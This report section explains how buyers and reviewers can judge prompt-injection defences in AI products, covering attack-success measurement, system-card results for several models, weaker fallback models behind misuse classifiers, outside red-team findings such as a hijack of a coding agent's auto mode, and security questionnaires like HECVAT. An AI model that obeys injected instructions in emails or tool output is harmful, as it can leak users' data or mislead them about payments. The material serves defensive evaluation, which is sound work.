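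When testing an agent, software can often check what happened, without relying on a judge. For example, testers can plant a unique fake account number in a mailbox and search everything the assistant sends for it. Exact checks can still miscount. Jain and colleagues first looked for forbidden text mainly in certain fields of the output, and counted 108 successes in 945 contests. Searching the whole output raised the total to 152, and in one scenario it raised the count for Opus from 0 to 11 out of 15. Some of the extra cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied, which broke the rule but revealed no secret. People should read every reported success and a sample of the reported failures before publishing a rate.

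### Everyday attackers and large budgets

A product team can fairly object that it will rarely face the kind of attacker these tests simulate. The evasion methods that Apruzzese and colleagues found in real phishing pages were decades old, and few fraudsters will make hundreds of attempts to reach one mailbox. A filter that stops common attacks reduces losses even if an expert can get past it.

Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they describe detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their contest provides some evidence for this. In a task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. But with PromptGuard in place, the success rate was higher than without a defence on five of six models, perhaps because different people attacked the defended and undefended versions.

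They gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it took to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs isn't secure. Athalye and colleagues had argued similarly that a classifier is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Reporting attack success at different budgets can settle part of this disagreement, because readers can then check the result for the budget they expect an attacker to have. In SecPO's results on AgentDojo, the average successful attack took 227 queries and cost $34.90 after the new training, up from 109 queries and $5.92 before it. These averages leave out the searches that failed. After the training, the search broke seven of the 80 cases and used its full 800 attempts on each of the other 73. Counting those failures, the attacker needed about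 8,600 queries for each success, up from about 300 before the training, an increase that the ASR alone does not show.

Costs in dollars go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues have since released a version of the same search that uses cheaper models and can make all 800 attempts on all 80 cases for less than $200, or about $2.50 per case, although it may be weaker than the original. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and the attacking model as well as the cost.

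A budget-based test can show whether an attack would cost more than it could earn and which of two defences makes the attacker work harder, but not how many people will try or how cheap a better method will be next year. An attacker who finds wording that works on many mailboxes pays for the search only once. Even a search costing a few hundred dollars is unlikely to deter a fraudster hoping to redirect a $10,000 invoice, so the mail assistant's team should plan for an attacker who can afford it.

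## What AI developers publish about their defences

Most companies that sell a language-model feature run it on a model from a supplier such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They can test their own filters and permissions, but they cannot see how the supplier trained the model or how it behaves without the supplier's safeguards. The supplier's system card is often the only evidence on those points.

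Each card describes particular versions of a model, and versions change quickly. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so a result for one may not hold for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. A team that uses any of these models should start with the card for its exact version. Anthropic's September 2026 card for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives enough detail about prompt injection to show what a buyer should look for.

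### The published results

Anthropic reports tests of Fable 5.1 on coding, tool use, web browsing and operating a computer through its screen. Two kinds of safeguard affect the results. Injection probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Misuse classifiers look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology, and the software passes those requests to an older Claude model, a step Anthropic calls fallback. The misuse classifiers stayed on in all the tests, so for safeguards, the table shows only whether the injection ones were on. The table also includes three results for other companies' models.

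| Model and task | Attacks | Attempts per case | Injection safeguards | ASR per attempt | ASR over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Saved, from public contests | 15 | Off | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mixed tasks | Saved, from public contests | 15 | As in the public service | – | 9.2% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Trained attacker, older version | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 78% (31 of 40) |
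| Fable 5.1, coding | Trained attacker, older version | 200 | On | 2.05% | 45% (18 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Trained attacker, newer version | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 95% (38 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Trained attacker, newer version | 200 | On | 12.80% | 90% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | Trained attacker | 200 | Off or on | 0.07% | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | Saved, found on Opus 4.7 | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 9% (10 of 110) |
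| Fable 5.1, browsing | Saved, found on Opus 4.7 | 10 | On | 0% | 0% (0 of 110) |
| GPT-5.6, contest scenarios | OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red | Several drafts, one submission | – | – | Under 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | OpenAI's own set | – | – | 8.5% not refused | – |

The first two rows are the best comparison between companies, because both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan ran this test, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. It chose 1,804 attacks from its public contests, all of which had worked on several models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the other companies' models, and most of the rest had an ASR between 24% and 53% over 15 attempts. The other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, while Fable 5.1 had no injection probes, so the comparison does not obviously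 favour Anthropic.

The contest participants did not attack any of the models in this comparison directly, because a targeted model would look worse than an untargeted one. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every model faced attacks written for other models. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, successful attacks worked far less often on other models than on the model they were written for. A new contest aimed at Fable 5.1 would therefore probably reveal more weaknesses.

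The two rows for each coding attacker are also comparable, since only the safeguards differ. The OpenAI rows are not comparable with the others, because GPT-Red's injections had helped to train GPT-5.6 and the last row measures refusals of a user's harmful requests rather than resistance to hidden instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the answers to the other 8.5% may have been useless to an attacker.

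A buyer has to pick the right test even within one company's report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates jailbreaks written in advance, jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, and prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes a low failure rate for attacks through the chat but a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content. A vendor selling a mail assistant should quote the rate for tools and outside content.

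For the mail assistant, the most relevant Anthropic result is probably the tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, where Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 0.0% over 15 attempts. That is encouraging, but the attacks tried to cause harmful actions such as data theft and unintended payments. They did not cover false payment details, the other half of the assistant's threat model. The results with safeguards on come from tests of Anthropic's own protections, so a company that builds on the bare model should use the other rows unless Anthropic confirms that its product will have the same protections.

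### One model, two rates

A reader's impression of Fable 5.1's computer-use result can depend on which of two accurate figures a vendor quotes. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 14 cases. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt was 0.07%. The two successes were in different cases, so the ASR over 200 attempts was 2/14, or 14%.

The two rates are consistent. If each attempt had an independent 0.07% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 13% of cases, and one with 25 attempts in about 1.8%. The higher figure is the better guide for the mail assistant, because an attacker can practise on a separate account before sending the 25 emails. But that figure is very uncertain: with only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 43%.

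The same calculation fails for the older coding attacker. With a 9.26% success rate per attempt, 200 attempts should break almost every case, but nine of the 40 cases resisted all 200.

A buyer needs both rates to judge a safeguard. Against the newer coding attacker, turning on the probes cut the attack success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of cases broken fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would slow down an attacker who can keep trying, giving the defender more chances to notice, but they would not stop one who can make 200 attempts undetected.

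Anthropic says it designed these tests to favour the attacker, who practises on the test cases and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually do not know the exact task, and repeated attempts may expose them. But Gray Swan trained its coding attackers against earlier Claude models and then ran them unchanged on Fable 5.1. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better, as McFadden and colleagues' attacker did when they retrained it on hardened malware detectors.

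### The same model under different tests

Comparing cards from different months can be as misleading as comparing cards from different companies. The Decoder reports Anthropic's July results on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports the June coding result for Fable 5. The September card has new figures for the same models.

| Model and test | Earlier ASR | Later ASR | Known changes to the test |
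|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, contest attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% (July) | 4.8% (September) | Nine new cases and 670 new attacks |
| Fable 5, contest attacks, 15 attempts | 2.8% (July) | 6.5% (September) | Nine new cases and 670 new attacks |
| Fable 5, coding, per attempt | 0.41% (June) | 9.70% (September) | Results include fallback to older models |
| Opus 5, coding, per attempt | 2.68% (older attacker) | 90.93% (newer attacker) | Attacker trained for longer on more varied attacks |

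None of these increases means the model got worse. On the September test, Fable 5.1's ASR of 1.0% was almost five times lower than Opus 5's. A buyer who compared it with Opus 5's July figure of 2.0% would conclude that the ASR had only halved.

The increase in Fable 5's coding result is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 answered almost all of the requests in the September test, but its own ASR in June was only 2.09%, so fallback alone probably does not explain the increase. Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some earlier runs as having no reasoning when the models had reasoned before answering.

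The last row shows how quickly a good result can go out of date. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a comment reposted by Willison (2026), and tests at the time supported him. By September, a better attacker could hijack the model in all 40 coding cases, with or without probes. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts in February. But on computer use, attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

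Newer and larger models are not always harder to hijack. The newer coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, when the model reasoned before answering and no probes were used. Sonnet 5 also had the lowest attack success rate in the browsing test without safeguards, at 0.28%. On computer use, however, attacks against it succeeded 2.25% of the time, about 30 times as often as against Fable 5.1. A team should choose a model based on attack results for the kind of work its product does.

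### When an older model answers

Because of fallback, the model a customer contracts for may not be the one that handles an attack. In the older coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. With the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among these, rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

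The misuse classifier made the product more vulnerable to hijacking because it sent many coding tasks to a fallback model that is easier to hijack. The effect depends on the task, since using the fallback model made no clear difference on Gray Swan's benchmark of contest attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The zeros for Fable 5.1 may overstate its robustness. Injections that ask for something like a cyberattack are the most likely to trigger the classifier, so Fable 5.1 may have faced the milder attacks. Mythos has looser classifiers and would probably handle more such requests itself, so a buyer considering it would need a separate test.

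*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early tests, and that Anthropic considers them just as robust. Opus 4.8 still answers the requests that Fable blocks for cybersecurity reasons. If fewer coding tasks now reach Opus 4.8, Fable 5.2 may be harder to hijack. A buyer can check this prediction against the prompt-injection section of the new card, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews.

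### What outside testers found

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the widest gap between a commissioned test and an outside one. Its auto mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection cases ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this setup that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

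Both results can be correct. With no successes in 72 cases, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 4%, but only for attacks like those in the test. The result is evidence that the defences work against familiar injections, and Rehberger's attack was of a new kind. It contained no harmful instruction for a safety check to detect. It set up an ordinary task so that the agent's own reasonable steps ended in running the attacker's code. Rehberger's success rate is for a single attack, so it does not estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

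Security vendors also publish tests of named models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has broken. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from showing that they work, while model developers have the opposite incentive.

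An outside test can also show how a model gets a good score. Reco, another security vendor, found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had almost the same safety score. Opus 4.8 usually declined and explained what was suspicious. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Both outcomes stop the attack, but a user who gets an empty response can't tell whether the assistant found an attack or malfunctioned.

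Developers and outside testers sometimes disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous content past its safeguards. Only the developer can do such a review, so outsiders have to take the result on trust. Whether the product returned an output also matters more to a buyer than which model wrote it.

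Testers who can switch safeguards off can find weaknesses that a test of the finished product would miss. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of the model with different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked for help with evading biological screening. With all safeguards on, every version refused every request. But an early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same condition. The classifiers had masked a weakness in the model's own training. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and the model went on sale on 17 November.

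### How much to disclose

Buyers need to know where the attacks came from, how many attempts were made, which safeguards were in use and which model answered. For example, only the breakdown of fallback responses showed that Fable 5.1's weakness in coding came mostly from Opus 4.8. Knowing this, a customer can restrict what the agent may do after a fallback.

Attackers can use the same breakdown to learn that requests which trigger the cyber classifier may reach a model that is easier to hijack. Developers therefore have a reason to withhold some details, and that reason gets stronger as models become able to do more damage.

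The dispute is mainly about how much detail to publish. A developer can publish success rates and attempt counts, which give an attacker little practical help. The wording of a working attack would help an attacker a lot, so the developer can share it only with testers. Publication also lets others catch mistakes and compare results over time.

Hiding the existence of a safeguard is harder to justify. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI by altering prompts or steering the model's internal activity, without telling users. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed this plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. Secrecy would have made the limit harder to work around, but users could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary failure, and outside testers could have unknowingly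 measured the weakened model.

Independent reviewers can see material that the public cannot. For its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asks internal and external reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate. Such a review helps a buyer only if the reviewers are free to object in public.

Anthropic now requires external evaluators to keep its misuse classifiers on. This protects a powerful model from theft or misuse during testing and gives results closer to what customers experience, but it also prevents the kind of comparison, with and without safeguards, that exposed the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could protect its model and still allow that comparison by giving a few vetted testers access without the safeguards and publishing the rates they measure for each configuration.

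## Answering and checking a security questionnaire

System cards cover a supplier's model, but a buyer also needs evidence about the product a vendor has built on it. Large organisations often collect this with a security questionnaire, which the vendor completes before the sale. A reviewer working for the buyer checks the answers and asks about gaps. The buyer then decides whether to purchase the product and which functions to switch on. US universities share a questionnaire called the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). The University of Massachusetts (UMass) system requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier whose products use AI or machine learning.

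### What a review can verify

A reviewer can check documents and simple controls fairly well. A test report has a date, a scope and a product version, which the reviewer can compare with the product on sale. If a vendor claims that its mail assistant never writes to a new address without the user's approval, the reviewer can test this on a trial account. But the reviewer cannot see how the vendor trained the model, and even a long test leaves out attacks nobody has thought of yet.

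Audit reports are of limited help in assessing machine-learning features. *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, from EDUCAUSE, the US association for technology in higher education, explains that most colleges accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report as a thorough review by an independent auditor. For this report, accountants check whether a company's controls, such as its rules on who may change the software, worked over a period of months. The report is useful evidence that a stranger cannot replace the model. Auditors normally don't test how the model handles emails containing injected instructions, so the report is usually not evidence about that risk.

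The person completing the form may not know the answer either. EDUCAUSE advises vendors to pass the form to whoever knows the product best, which can mean several people. This matters for questions about adversarial training, which concern both security and data science, because those teams may never have worked together.

Software now drafts some of the answers. Aguardic offers a tool that writes them from a set of standard policies. According to its website, the answers describe controls that go live once the customer has set up its workspace, so a vendor in a hurry could submit a fluent description of a control it has not switched on. Reviewers are also looking at automation, the subject of EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a webinar for university staff. If a reviewer uses a language model this way, the completed questionnaire could contain a prompt injection,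 because it is text from an outsider.

### How HECVAT 4 works

Volunteers from universities and companies maintain HECVAT with EDUCAUSE, which provides it free to universities and their vendors. Version 4 came out in February 2025 and added a set of questions about AI (EDUCAUSE Review, *HECVAT 4*, 2025). SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing vendor security reviews, counts 321 questions in its guide *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), 32 of them about AI.

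A review has five steps:

1. The vendor answers eight required questions, which determine the sections that apply to its product. The AI section opens if the product has AI features or will have them within 12 months.
2. The vendor states whether the product uses machine learning, a large language model or both. Each choice opens its own branch of questions.
3. The vendor answers the questions and adds explanations.
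4. The reviewer's sheet compares each answer with a "compliant response" chosen by the people who wrote the question. A match raises the vendor's score and a mismatch lowers it. Questions marked as critical count most.
5. The reviewer reads the explanations, changes any score that seems wrong, and can return the form with notes asking for more detail.

EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* says reviewers may override the compliant response, change a question's importance or mark it as non-negotiable. This matters because the automatic score depends only on whether each answer matches the compliant response. A bare "yes" scores the same as one supported by a test report until the reviewer intervenes.

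Some vendors have tried to keep the reviewer from intervening. Feldman, an IT security manager at Montgomery College, wrote to a mailing list in 2021 about a vendor that had scored its own answers. The vendor sent them as a PDF and refused to provide the spreadsheet, so she could not do the assessment herself.

EDUCAUSE asks vendors to update the form at least once a year, and they can send the same copy to every customer. Claims about attacks can go out of date much sooner, as Opus 5's good results did in about two months.

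### The item on adversarial training

The machine-learning branch covers separating training data from live data, access to the training data, and protection against poisoning, among other subjects. Its sixth item, AIML-06, is about defending the model itself. HECVAT Pro's *ML Model Defense Mechanisms*, from a site that sells guidance on the form, paraphrases the question as whether the vendor has built defences to stop attackers from tricking or manipulating its AI. The main example is adversarial training.

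HECVAT Pro lists the item as critical, with a weight of 10 out of 10. It would therefore remain in the shorter review that EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* describes, which covers only the critical questions. HECVAT Pro paraphrases version 4.1.0, but EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* page now offers version 4.1.6, so a vendor should answer the wording in the current workbook.

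The item covers both adversarial training and other defences, so a vendor can truthfully answer "yes" without having used adversarial training, for example if it only filters its inputs. According to SaltyCloud, vendors must elaborate on either answer, and a vendor that answers "no" must explain its other safeguards or how it manages the risk.

For the language-model branch, SaltyCloud instead lists limits on the model's privileges, boundaries separating the model from its data and plugins, human approval for high-impact actions, restrictions on tools, and usage quotas. It also lists questions about training data and about how the vendor tunes and validates the model, but none about adversarial training.

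The mail assistant's vendor may therefore not have to say anywhere on the form whether anyone trained the model to ignore injected instructions, because AIML-06 does not apply if the vendor ticks only "large language model". If the product also uses a small classifier to screen emails, the vendor should tick both boxes, but its answer to AIML-06 might then describe only the classifier. A reviewer should ask about the language model directly. The language-model branch does cover limits on what the model can do, which makes the omission less serious.

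### HITRUST

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, instead requires a vendor to evaluate whether it needs measures such as adversarial training or randomised smoothing to make its models more resistant to evasion and poisoning. The vendor must document this evaluation, repeat it at least every six months, revisit it after any security incident involving the AI system, and implement whatever measures it finds necessary.

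This demand makes more sense for the many products that do not need a hardened model. A vendor could meet it by showing that nobody gains much from fooling its model, or that a simpler control addresses the risk.

However, the assessor checks the decision, not the model's resistance to attack. HITRUST suggests that the assessor inspect the documents, confirm that the vendor has implemented the measures it chose, and look for evidence that it repeated the evaluation on time. Its example of a measurement is the percentage of the vendor's models that have been through the evaluation, which could be 100% even if the vendor has never tested any of them with an attack. HITRUST has a separate requirement for security evaluations such as red-teaming, so a buyer should ask for those results and, separately, what the vendor does about poisoning.

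The requirement applies only to non-generative models, so it does not cover the mail assistant's language model. More relevant requirements among HITRUST's 44 for AI include red-teaming, input and output filters, and limits on what a generative model may access.

A vendor can also "inherit" some requirements by relying on another company's certified controls. HITRUST gives the example of a firm that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse customer reviews and would probably want to inherit training-data security from OpenAI. This is reasonable for work that only the supplier can do, but inherited controls provide no evidence about the vendor's own prompts, tools and permissions, which determine how much harm a hijacked assistant can do.

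A HITRUST certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the type of assessment. In a sample letter, HITRUST says the certificate stays valid only if there is no reportable breach and no significant change in the company's controls or processes that might affect its ability to meet the criteria. A buyer should ask whether the vendor counts a new model as a significant change.

### Other control lists and the law

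The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, divides the work by role. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), a company that builds an application on a model is responsible for controls in its own infrastructure and services. The mail assistant's vendor would be an application provider, its supplier a model provider, and the university an AI customer. The group's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that the customer's procurement policies and contracts include audit requirements for vendors. Dividing the work this way makes it harder for a vendor to answer every question by referring to its supplier.

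Under the UK's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, developers should test their models and systems before release. The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's catalogue among its references, and a vendor can use either to name the attacks it has tested. Because the code is voluntary, a vendor's promise to follow it gives buyers little assurance without the test results.

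Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not require adversarial training or set a maximum attack success rate (ASR).

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as grading students or ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary mail assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. A vendor cannot prove robustness today by citing Article 15, because that duty does not apply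 yet and may never apply to its product.

### Answers that vendors have published

Completed questionnaires are hard to find in public. EDUCAUSE does not collect them, and in July 2025 it retired an index of completed copies, many of which had become outdated. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides its HECVAT to customers through the AWS Artifact portal. When Vodila (2025) asked on Atlassian's community forum for a HECVAT covering the company's new AI features, another member suggested contacting the account manager. HITRUST also requires certified companies to limit what they release about their models, tools and safety checks, though they can still share details with a buyer under a confidentiality agreement.

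Two completed HECVATs are public, one from Cursive Technology (2025) and one from Proctorio, which sells exam-monitoring software. Both use older versions of the form, so neither contains an answer to AIML-06. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* contains OpenAI's answers to a voluntary questionnaire for developers of advanced AI. The table sorts five answers from these three documents. Most are about audits, but a vendor could answer a question about adversarial training in the same ways.

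| Kind of answer | Published example | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with evidence | OpenAI describes its testing, links to system cards and names outside testers | Cards for current models, since the answer cites GPT-4o and o1 |
| Yes, without evidence attached | Proctorio has audit reports, available on request | The reports |
| Yes, without evidence attached | Proctorio has completed a Cloud Security Alliance self-assessment | A copy, which the form asks vendors to include |
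| Reliance on a supplier | Cursive has had no SOC 2 audit, but its hosting company, AWS, has outside certifications | Evidence about Cursive's own software and staff |
| Not applicable | Cursive writes "N/A" in a space for anything that would help the reviewer | A description of its security environment |

Five answers are far too few to show how common each kind is, and an answer on one subject is weak evidence of a vendor's care elsewhere. Cursive does give a clear "no" on the audit, and adds that it is in a position to pursue one in future.

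None of the five is a "no" supported by a specific alternative safeguard. Splunk's documentation for an AI assistant gives vendors an example of such a safeguard. The compiler, which turns source code into working software, prevents the assistant from sending the values returned by a tool to the outside company that runs the model. By default, the model receives only the number of results and the time the search took. A reviewer with access to the code can check this control without trusting the model's judgement.

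"Not applicable" can also be a good answer if the vendor explains it. For example, a vendor whose product has no predictive model has nothing to report in the machine-learning branch. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) asks vendors to explain every "N/A" and to indicate what evidence supports their other answers. A reviewer using HECVAT can make the same requests in the notes.

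### A weak and a strong answer

Suppose a university asks the mail assistant's vendor whether it has used adversarial training or other defences to protect the model. A weak answer might read:

> Yes. Our assistant uses industry-leading adversarial training and multiple layers of protection. Our model provider tests continuously against all known attacks, and a human is always in the loop.

A vendor that has done no work of its own could still answer that its supplier trained and tested the model and that a human is in the loop. The supplier may have trained the model only against jailbreaks, and its tests would not have included the vendor's tools. The human may be a user who reads a false account number and sends money to it. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) warns vendors that phrases such as "human in the loop" and "the vendor handles testing" must be backed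 by a specific role, control or evidence. It also asks vendors to explain how they test and what they found.

The table shows a stronger answer, with invented figures.

| Part | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | Yes, for indirect prompt injection. We have not trained the model against jailbreaks. |
| Threat model | An outsider practises without limit on a separate account, then sends the user up to 25 emails. The attack succeeds if private data reaches an outside address or the assistant gives the user false payment details. |
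| Who trained what | Another company trained the open-weight base model. In September 2026, we fine-tuned it on 15,000 tasks containing injected emails. A search program optimised the injections against the model as it trained. |
| Other safeguards | Ordinary code requires the user's approval for mail to a new address, and displays a warning if an account number differs from the one last paid. |
| Test | From 2 to 13 November 2026, an outside firm attacked the complete product, version 3.2, with all safeguards on. The testers knew the design. In each of 200 cases, they made 800 practice attempts, then sent their 25 best emails to a fresh account. |
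| Attack success rate | Data theft succeeded in 2 of 100 cases and false payment details in 7 of 100. When the firm repeated the test with the original model and the same safeguards, the figures were 19 and 46. |
| Ordinary use | The assistant completed 276 of 300 harmless tasks, compared with 279 before our training. The code displayed needless warnings on 12 of 20,000 ordinary emails (0.06%). |
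| Remaining risk | Most successful attacks involved suppliers that the user had never paid, so the code had no earlier account number to compare. We tested only in English. |
| Updates | We repeat the test after any change to the model or its tools, and at least every six months. Customers can read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. |

The comparison with the original model matters most for the claim about training, because without it the reviewer could not tell whether the low rates came from the training or the code. The firm also searched for new attacks on each version, so it did not test the original model only on attacks written for its replacement.

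The answer also gives the reviewer enough information to estimate the risk. With 7 successes in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR is about 3% to 14%. If a fraudster put the same effort into 200 similar mailboxes, the best estimate is 14 successes, but the number could plausibly be from 6 to 28. Unlike the weak answer, this one would let the university decide, for example, that its finance office should not use the assistant for invoices from new suppliers, while everyone else may use it normally.

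All this may not fit in a spreadsheet cell. Purdue's form lets vendors point to the page or section of an attachment, which works well if the cell still states the threat model, the main result and the date.

### When "no" is the better answer

Many vendors rent a model and cannot change how it was trained. One of them might answer as follows, again with invented figures:

> No, we rent the model and have not trained it. The supplier has published injection tests for the version we use, but those tests did not include our tools or false payment details. Our assistant can read and summarise mail, but it cannot send mail, open links or load outside images. It never displays account numbers from an email, and directs users to the original message instead. In November 2026, our own testers made 800 practice attempts in each of 100 cases and sent the best 25 emails to a fresh account. No private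 data left the system, but in 11 cases the summary described a fraudulent change of bank account as genuine.

This answer is more useful than the vague "yes" because the reviewer can check its most important claims, such as whether the assistant has a tool for sending mail. If the code works as described, an email that deceives the model still cannot make the assistant send the mailbox to a stranger. The vendor also admits a weakness that users need to know about, so the university can tell them to confirm any change of account by telephone.

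The "no" has weaknesses too. The vendor used its own testers, who had less reason than outsiders to try hard. The test covered only 100 cases, so the reviewer should rely more on the absence of a sending tool than on the test. Users also can't send replies through the assistant, which may be why they wanted the assistant.

The vendor with the vague "yes" may have the safer product, but the buyer cannot tell. HECVAT's automatic score could favour that vendor if "yes" is the compliant response to AIML-06. A reviewer can correct this by marking the documented "no" as compliant and the unsupported "yes" as non-compliant, and explaining both changes in the notes.

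A vendor that has done no adversarial training or testing can still answer honestly. Purdue asks vendors without a formal procedure to describe their planned approach and how they will validate it. For the mail assistant, the vendor could give a date for the first outside test and promise to keep sending switched off until then. The reviewer should count this as a plan and check on that date whether the test has happened.

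### Follow-up questions

Most first answers will be incomplete. The table lists follow-up questions a reviewer can send, the evidence to request with each, and signs that the claim is poorly supported.

| Question | Evidence to request | Signs of an empty claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks did you use in training? | A list of attack types, including those kept back for testing | "All known attacks", or only random changes to the input |
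| Who trained the model that answers our users? | Exact versions, including any fallback model, and the supplier's card for each | A card for a different version, or no knowledge of fallbacks |
| Who attacked the product, and what did they know? | The full test report, with its scope and the safeguards in use | Only saved attacks written for other models |
| How many cases and attempts were there? | Counts of successes, with the ASR at several numbers of attempts | A percentage without counts |
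| How well does the product work without attacks? | The false-positive rate and the share of tasks completed, before and after the defence | "No effect on performance", with no figures |
| What has changed since the test? | A list of changes to the model, prompts and tools, with any repeated tests | A test older than the current model |
| Which attacks still succeed? | A description of each kind, and what the buyer can do about it | "None" |
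| How can outsiders report a new attack? | A disclosure policy that covers prompt injection, and the usual time to a fix | No contact address, or a policy that excludes attacks on the model |

Honest vendors will sometimes fail one of these checks. A small firm may have had only enough money for 50 cases, and sometimes every attack in a test does fail. When a report lists no successful attacks, as the one on Claude Code's auto mode did, the reviewer should ask how hard the testers tried.

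The last question in the table concerns weaknesses that appear after the sale. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the vulnerability-disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They point out that finding and fixing these weaknesses depends on vendors receiving and rewarding reports from researchers. A policy written for ordinary software may leave a researcher unsure whether the vendor wants reports of injected emails.

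The buyer can also ask for an independent test of a product that filters a model's inputs and outputs. The testing company SecureIQLab (2026) has published a plan for testing AI security products that covers attacks on inputs and outputs, false positives, and a process for vendors to dispute the results. A vendor that mentions such a plan should be able to provide its own result, with the date and product version.

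### A short test by the reviewer

A reviewer with a trial account and the vendor's permission can check part of the answer in an afternoon:

1. Send the trial mailbox an email that hides a harmless instruction, such as to include a made-up word in every summary. Ask the assistant to summarise the inbox.
2. Send an invoice with a false account number but no instruction. Ask the assistant how to pay that supplier.
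3. Ask the assistant to follow the directions in a colleague's email, to see whether it ignores legitimate guidance.
4. Ask it to write to a new address, and check that the approval screen shows the full address and the attachments.
5. Repeat each request several times with different wording.

If the product fails any step, that is a good reason to return to the vendor, especially if the vendor claimed in the questionnaire that the failure could not happen. Passing proves much less. Even if 20 independent injection attempts all fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 14%, and a reviewer's improvised emails are far weaker than attacks from an optimised search.

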